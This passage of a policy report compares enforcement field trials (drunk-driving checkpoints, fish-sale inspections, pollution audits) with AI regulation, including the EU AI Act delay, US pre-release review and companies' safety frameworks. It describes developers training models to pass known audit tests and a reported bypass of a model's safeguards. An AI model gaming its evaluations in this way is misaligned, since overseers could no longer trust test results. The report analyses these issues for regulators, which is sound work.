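- π, the probability that the crackdown is still going on,
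- λ, the probability that the police check a given road on any night of the crackdown,
- η, the probability that the crackdown ends after any given night.

A driver who meets a checkpoint knows that the crackdown is on, so π for the next night is 1 − η. A driver who takes a road and sees no police lowers π to

(1 − η) · π(1 − λ) / [π(1 − λ) + 1 − π].

Suppose π is 80 percent, λ is 50 percent and η is 10 percent. After one clear trip, a driver lowers π to 60 percent. A driver who stays at home lowers it only to 72 percent, to allow for the chance that the crackdown has just ended. People who have stopped driving drunk are therefore the slowest to discover that the police have gone.

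The researchers fitted the model's parameters to the arrests and accidents. According to their estimates, drivers at first expected a crackdown to last about three days. Their initial opinion about the main road was so weak that a single checkpoint convinced them the police were there nearly every night. On the second road, they expected checks on only 0.6 percent of nights, but they disliked meeting the police so much that even this small chance kept them away while they thought a crackdown was on. They believed that the police never checked the third road, so some drivers who stopped using the main road switched to it. Fixed checkpoints never corrected this belief, but when checkpoints rotated, one encounter on the third road changed a driver's mind.

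Drivers in the model can also take a road partly to find out whether the police are still there. This motive was negligible, and a version in which drivers think only about the current night fits the nightly arrests almost as well as the full model. A version in which every driver immediately hears about every checkpoint fits much worse.

With these estimates, Duflo and colleagues looked for the best way to use 20 checkpoints in 90 days. They varied only the length of the campaign and the share of checkpoints on the main road, and assumed that the police would hold every checkpoint:

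| What drivers expect | Do police announce the start? | Best length | Share on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 82 days | 35% | 36% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 77 days | 20% | 46% |
| The true policy | No | 21 days | 75% | 90% |
| The true policy | Yes | Over 31 days | Almost any | Nearly 100% |

Drivers who have never experienced a long crackdown need a long one to convince them that the police are checking every road. If drivers already know the policy, the police only have to show that the crackdown has started, which they can do fastest on the busiest road. The police must still make a few checks on the other roads, or drivers would know that those roads were unpoliced.

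The last row is the closest to the textbook Stackelberg solution, because drivers know the policy, hear the announcement and believe it. The same 20 checkpoints achieve almost three times as much as in the first row. Duflo and colleagues note that such powerful announcements could tempt the police to announce crackdowns they never carry out. Drivers would eventually stop believing the announcements, and the paper does not establish how effective they would then be.

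The simulated policies are less certain than the results of the trial, and many of the estimates have large standard errors. When the researchers analyzed data generated by the model in the same way as the real accident data, fixed checkpoints did slightly better than rotating ones. Rotation did better only when they compared stations within districts instead of following each station over time. The recommendations also changed when Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) revised *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*. The best campaign became 100 days for drivers with the estimated beliefs, and 20 days with 90 percent of the checkpoints on the main road for drivers who knew the policy.

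### Fish inspections in Chile

Drivers in Rajasthan avoided the police by changing roads, and fish vendors in Chile learned to pass inspections while still breaking the rules. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish breeds. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries agency to test different ways of enforcing the ban (*Slippery Fish*, 2022). Inspectors confiscated any hake they found on sale and fined the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings.

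The vendors worked in 106 groups, each of which moved among several street markets during the week. The researchers assigned 83 groups to inspections and randomized the timing and frequency of the visits. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a regular schedule and 44 on days that the researchers varied at random. They visited 49 of the 83 groups once a week and the other 34 more often, typically twice a week. Separately, the agency sent letters, flyers and posters to some neighborhoods, asking people not to buy hake in September.

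To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers, who posed as ordinary customers and asked for hake even if none was on display. The shoppers did not know which markets were receiving inspections. They found the following changes in the share of stalls where they could buy hake, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the information campaign:

| Treatment | Change in percentage points | Cost per hake saved |
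|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | −6.0 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | −19.2 | $4.51 |
| More than one inspection a week | −7.0 | $17.79 |
| One inspection a week | −16.2 | $4.13 |
| Information campaign | −13 | $4.98 |

These changes are in addition to a fall of 36 points in the untreated markets over the same month. The difference between predictable and unpredictable visits is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the difference between frequent and weekly visits is not (p = 0.28), so the trial does not establish that frequent visits were worse. However, doubling the visits cost much more and produced no detectable benefit.

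Predictable visits failed mainly because vendors could sell elsewhere. The same vendors offered more hake at the markets and on the weekdays where they had not met an inspector. This comparison is not randomized, because the agency chose which of a group's markets to inspect, but it fits the trial's main result.

Even where visits were unpredictable, vendors could learn how inspectors worked. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said that fishermen had caught it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake in September was illegal too, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many of these vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh.

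In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, each visit teaches a vendor two things. It raises θ, the vendor's estimate of the chance of another visit, and g, the vendor's chance of escaping a fine by hiding the fish. If v is the profit from selling, F the fine and c the cost of hiding, the vendor expects to earn

- v − θF by selling openly,
- v − θF(1 − g) − c by hiding the fish,
- 0 by not selling.

In their simulations, F is 18, c is 0.1 and v averages 1. A vendor who puts the chance of a visit at 10 percent would lose 0.80 by selling openly. After five visits, g is about 0.08, and the vendor would still lose 0.75 by hiding the fish. After seven visits, g is 0.62 and the vendor would earn 0.21 by hiding, so a vendor who had stopped selling starts again. Vendors reach this point sooner when inspections are frequent.

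However, frequent inspections also raise θ, and g never exceeds 0.7 in the simulations. Once θ is above one in six, even the most experienced vendor with v = 1 is better off not selling. In the simulations, frequent visits therefore work better at first, worse from about the 12th to the 24th period, and better again after that. The trial lasted only a month, too short to test whether frequent visits would eventually have worked better.

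The mystery shoppers' observations fit the model's account of evasion. In untreated markets more than 10 kilometers from any inspected group, no vendors hid or froze hake after the inspections began. In inspected groups, 7.2 percent of vendors sold frozen hake and 3.2 percent sold hidden hake. Among the stalls there that still sold hake, the share that hid or froze it rose to nearly 70 percent by the end of the month and to almost 100 percent after a fourth visit.

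This evasion would have misled a regulator that relied on its inspectors' reports. Inspections reduced open sales of fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points, but the reduction in all sales was only 13.0 points and not statistically significant. The information campaign reduced all sales by about the same amount, and vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or freeze fish, since no inspectors visited them. The Chilean government chose to expand the campaign the following year. Unpredictable weekly visits might have been cheaper per fish saved, but officials expected vendors to find new ways around them.

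### Inspectors' discretion in Gujarat

Random inspections can be wasteful if inspectors already know where to look. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2018) studied this problem in a trial with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator normally decided which factories to inspect for pollution. In the trial, it doubled inspections for a random group of factories, and the researchers assigned the extra visits at random.

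The extra visits improved compliance only slightly. The regulator's own visits found more extreme polluters, because inspectors used what they knew about each factory to decide where to go. In the researchers' model of these choices, half the factories received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. According to the model, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

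The drivers and vendors could go elsewhere, so the police and the fisheries agency gained by being hard to predict. A factory cannot move when it expects an inspector, and its past emissions are a good guide to its present ones, so the Gujarat regulator gained more from choosing which factories to inspect. A regulator that can't tell which AI developers are likely to skip tests is in the same position as the police. One that has incident reports or employee complaints could use some of its audits on the most likely offenders and assign the rest at random.

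The Gujarat result supports a narrower kind of flexibility than the discretion economists debate when they compare it with rules. Inspectors could decide whom to visit, but the trial didn't let them change the pollution standards or cancel penalties after factories had invested in cleaner equipment. If a regulator could describe the relevant evidence of pollution in advance, it could keep much of the benefit of this flexibility by committing to a rule that bases inspections on that evidence.

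### Random checks under a fixed rule

In both the Rajasthan and Chile trials, the leader played a fixed mixed strategy, as the regulator does in the audit game when it commits to auditing a quarter of releases. The research team in Rajasthan drew each station's schedule before the campaign, and the location changed from night to night under a fixed rule. In Chile, the unpredictable inspections fell on different days, but their number per week was constant. The results therefore support randomizing, but they don't show that a leader gains by changing its rule once followers have adapted.

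The end of the Rajasthan campaign was the closest thing to a revision. Drivers stayed cautious for weeks after the police stopped checking, as a mean-based learner does after a period of heavy auditing ends. But the police had never promised to continue, so the trial did not test how drivers would react to a broken promise. The researchers also did not run a second campaign to see whether drivers who had been through the first would return to the road sooner.

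In Kar and colleagues' experiments, the defender revised its patrols after every round. But the experiments mainly compared models for planning those revisions, so they provide less evidence about whether a defender should revise at all.

### How far drivers and vendors resemble AI companies

Drivers and vendors learned much faster than the no-regret bounds in the earlier sections require. One checkpoint could be enough to change a driver's route, and by their fourth inspection nearly all vendors who were still selling hake had learned to hide or freeze it. A developer with four major releases a year, each audited, would have had four inspections after one year. A real company may therefore adapt in far fewer rounds than the thousands that the theorems may need.

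An AI company would probably notice sooner that enforcement had stopped. A driver who stays at home can't see that the checkpoint has gone, but a developer that runs its safety tests still knows whether an auditor came. Companies can also hire lawyers, follow the regulator's budget and hear about audits of their competitors. They may be closer to the version of the bandit model in which everyone hears about every checkpoint. In that version, which fits the real drivers badly, all drivers stay sober for a few days after a checkpoint and then return to the road together. A regulator of well-informed companies should therefore not count on months of compliance after its audits end.

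A single driver cannot change police policy by driving differently, and in the estimated model, looking ahead made little difference to what drivers did. A large AI developer, however, might comply or resist partly to influence next year's rules, like the followers in models where followers look ahead. The factories in Gujarat are a better comparison here, because they are companies that deal with the same regulator for years, although a factory's emissions are easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

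The evasion in Chile is probably the most relevant finding for AI audits. If an auditor runs the same safety tests on every release, the developer learns what they cover and can train its model to pass them without making it safer elsewhere. Auditing more releases would give the developer more chances to learn. The Chilean inspectors varied when they came but always used the same search routine, so we can't tell from the trial how much they would have gained by changing what they searched.

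## The record: AI rules that were announced and then changed

In the trials in India and Chile, the authorities never went back on an announcement. Lawmakers, governments and AI companies have gone back on announced AI rules several times in recent years. In each case, the rule-maker may have learned something new, given in to lobbying by the companies it regulates, or faced a time-inconsistency problem. All three explanations fit the same order of events, so dates alone can't show which is right. It helps more to know exactly what changed, and whether the rule-maker already knew its stated reason for the change when it announced the rule.

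### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with a staggered timetable. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Duties for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. Companies needed technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but European standards bodies missed their spring 2025 deadline for writing them.

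| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 3, 2025 | Heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, ask for a two-year pause |
| July 4, 2025 | A spokesman for the European Commission rules out any pause |
| November 19, 2025 | The Commission proposes a delay as part of its "Digital Omnibus" |
| April 2026 | Parliament and the member states fail to agree on it |
| May 7, 2026 | They reach a provisional deal |
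| June 29, 2026 | The member states adopt it, after Parliament's vote on June 16 |
| July 27, 2026 | The amendment enters into force, six days before the old deadline |

The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those inside products, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates, with the duties starting earlier if it found that the standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the member states replaced this contingent rule with fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will stay the same even if the standards are ready early.

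Companies responded differently to different parts of the Act. Most leading developers of general-purpose models signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in the summer of 2025, although Meta refused. Much less public evidence shows how companies responded to the rules for high-risk systems. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that industry and member states doubted whether companies and regulators would be ready, but does not say how many companies had prepared.

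Waiting was a reasonable gamble by early 2026. Suppose a company wastes 1 unit by preparing for August 2026 if lawmakers move the deadline, and loses 4 units by being unprepared if they don't. It should then wait if it thinks a delay is more than 80 percent likely. Lawmakers did move the deadline, so companies that waited may expect another delay before December 2027.

The Commission attributed the delay to late standards. Its executive vice president, Henna Virkkunen, denied that it was "backing down", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Much of the final text fits this explanation. Lawmakers left the duties for general-purpose models and most transparency rules on schedule, gave the EU's AI Office more powers, and banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

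Other changes had little to do with late standards. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, lawmakers extended relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones and narrowed the definition of a safety component. TRT World cites reports that large US and European technology companies lobbied for easier rules, and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators defended the package as a way to keep technology companies in Europe. Lobbying and late standards are compatible explanations, because the missing standards gave lobbyists a good argument.

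The delay also resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. If few companies prepare, enforcing the rules on time becomes so disruptive that lawmakers prefer to postpone them, and companies that foresee this have less reason to prepare. Companies' compliance budgets from 2024 and 2025 would help to test this by showing whether companies held back before or after they learned that the standards were late. If the standards are ready well before the next deadline and lawmakers still postpone it because companies are unprepared, late standards cannot be the explanation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time. If so, pressure for another delay is likely even with the standards in place.

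### The United States in 2026

The US government changed course within ten days. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. A draft that the White House had shelved in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

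| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic withdraws both from everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request |
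| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts its controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to both models |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| August 4 | Officials brief a few companies on the finished framework and tell them it will stay secret |

Anthropic withdrew the models from all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

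Whether the June 12 order broke a promise depends on how one reads the June 2 order. Section 3(c) of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the administration's later actions a "stark contradiction" of this clause. But the clause was a much weaker commitment than a quick reading suggests, because it limits only what that section authorizes, not what the Commerce Department may do under export-control law, and the order gives companies no rights enforceable in court.

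The government did have new information, a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks this technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls. However, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and the government imposed no such controls on those. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it. A technical assessment by the government would be a useful check, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

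Another explanation is hostility toward Anthropic. In February, the President had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that it was hard to tell whether safety or dislike had motivated the order. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the administration's concern went beyond one company, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's. The clearest test would be how the government reacts to a similar bypass of another company's safeguards.

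Time inconsistency is also possible. A government may promise light regulation while companies decide what to build, then want more control once a powerful model exists. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls had conditions that went well beyond the bypass. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to cooperate on protocols for future models and that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. But a government that had only just recognized the danger might have asked for the same conditions. Records of what officials expected to do when they signed the June order would help to distinguish the two explanations. The shelved draft shows only that some officials had already wanted longer access.

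The Center for American Progress considers it certain that OpenAI, when it limited GPT-5.6, had noticed what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but the sequence doesn't establish that the threat changed OpenAI's decision. OpenAI gave another reason in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It saw a short preview as the best route to a broad release while the framework was unfinished, and it objected to making such a process permanent. If OpenAI had agreed to a limited launch before June 12, the controls on Anthropic could not have been the cause.

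Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Two cases are little evidence for that, and in one of them the government acted only after the release. But the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a White House official, has said the government would likely use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". This supports Conner's description, because complying with a request backed by that threat is not really voluntary.

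Companies also have to guess what cooperation requires. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reported that the framework covers closed models but not open ones, and that it doesn't clearly define which capabilities count as state of the art. In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies involved were essentially relying on their memory of the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that companies outside the briefings may not take part because they know too little about it.

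On October 30, the White House's cyber office refused to release the framework to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement about the documents in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the office withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31.

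The government has a good reason to keep the exact tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But that reason doesn't apply to the length of a review, the criteria for choosing trusted partners or the grounds for stopping a release. A company that can't see these rules has nothing definite to respond to. Outsiders also can't tell whether the government has kept to its framework or quietly revised it, so the government can't build a reputation for following it.

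### Companies' own safety frameworks

AI companies also publish rules for themselves. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind what their capabilities required. That December, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in which it ruled out deploying any model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards.

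Both companies set procedures for changing their rules. At Anthropic, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors, and the company had to publish the new version before it took effect. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, an internal safety group recommends changes and the company's leadership decides on them, with a review at least once a year. Neither company imposed a waiting period like the two years that Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic policy, so either could change a rule just before following it became burdensome.

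| Date | Company | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Extends a testing interval from three months to six, and may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion as a risk category, and may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrows the range of insiders against whom it must protect its models at the security level called ASL-3 |
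| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces its promise to pause with a weaker one to consider delays in some circumstances, and adds regular public risk reports |

Anthropic said it revised its policy in February 2026 because rivals had kept going, governments had not acted, and the science of measuring risks had turned out less clear than it had hoped. Some of this was new information, but Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals might not pause. The first policy allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly. If Anthropic had always intended to pause only if others did, it could have made the promise conditional from the start, as it partly did in October 2024.

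The promise also looks like a case of time inconsistency. A promise to pause may win trust and encourage other companies to copy it well before the company has to act on it, whereas an actual pause lets rivals gain ground. The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3. A company with second thoughts would loosen a rule at that point, but its engineers would also be discovering which requirements were impractical. Internal records could show whether Anthropic would have met the old standard in time, and who proposed the change and why.

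Counting how often revisions tighten a rule would also help distinguish new information from time inconsistency. New information should sometimes lead a company to adopt stricter rules, even burdensome ones, whereas time inconsistency would only loosen them. Anthropic's record is mixed, since the February 2026 version added duties to report and, in some cases, to seek outside review. The timing of that version can also mislead. The dispute behind the President's order against using Anthropic's technology concerned military contracts, not the promise to pause, even though the order came three days after the new version appeared.

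Some clauses let a company relax its safeguards if a rival relaxes its own, which creates a further problem. If two companies have such clauses, either one can release both by relaxing first. OpenAI's framework limits this by requiring the company to confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make an adjustment more embarrassing, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

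Legislation can make such promises harder to break. SB 53, a California law enacted in September 2025, required large developers, from January 2026, to follow their published frameworks and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A developer therefore risks a penalty if it ignores its framework, but it can still lower its standards if it publishes a reason.

### California's electric car mandate

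The AI cases are too recent to show how companies behave after several revisions, but California's rule on electric cars has a much longer history. In 1990, the California Air Resources Board required the largest carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles, which in practice meant battery-powered cars.

| Year of decision | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2 percent of sales in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003 |
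| 1996 | No quota before 2003, but still 10 percent in that year |
| 1998 and 2001 | Very clean gasoline cars and hybrids may count toward most of the 10 percent |
| 2003 | Carmakers may instead build a small number of fuel-cell cars, starting with 250 across the industry by 2008 |
| 2012 | About 15 percent of sales by 2025, including plug-in hybrids |
| 2022 | 35 percent of sales in 2026, rising to 100 percent in 2035 |

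Carmakers both complied with the rules and resisted them. In return for the 1996 change, they agreed to put up to 3,750 electric cars with advanced batteries on the road. General Motors leased its EV1 to drivers from 1996, stopped building it in 1999, and later took back most of the cars and scrapped them. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler also joined a lawsuit against the 2001 version of the rules, and a federal judge blocked that version in 2002. The board relaxed the rules in 2003 partly to resolve the case.

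The 1996 relaxation is the change most plausibly based on new information. In 1995, a panel of battery experts commissioned by the board reported that suitable batteries would not be ready for 1998. But progress on batteries depended partly on how much the carmakers invested. If they expected the board to give way, they had less reason to invest, and the experts would then have honestly reported that the batteries weren't ready. New information and time inconsistency can therefore both explain a change, because disbelief in a rule can lead to the evidence for relaxing it. To separate the two, one could compare the research spending of carmakers subject to the rule with that of battery firms and carmakers outside it, before and after each sign that the board might relent.

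The carmakers could expect such signs regularly, because the board had told its staff in 1990 to report on the program every two years. Scheduled reviews let a regulator respond to what it learns, but they also give companies a date by which slow progress may benefit them. Fast progress can hurt companies by prompting stricter rules. General Motors had shown a prototype of its electric car in January 1990, months before the board adopted the mandate, and later accounts often credit the car with persuading the board that the rule was feasible. If those accounts are right, this was an early case of the ratchet effect.

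Lobbying is the best-documented explanation, since carmakers and oil companies campaigned openly against the mandate. But it does not explain why the board later tightened the rule. By then the technology had improved, and not every carmaker wanted a weaker rule. The board lets companies that exceed their quota sell credits to those that fall short, and Tesla, which makes only electric cars, earned large sums this way. Relaxing the rule would have lowered the value of its credits.

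The most recent reversal came from the federal government, not the board. California needs a federal waiver to set its own emission rules for cars, and in June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the waiver for the 2022 version. California sued to restore it. Carmakers that had planned for the 2026 quota were right about the state's resolve, but the state could no longer enforce its rule.
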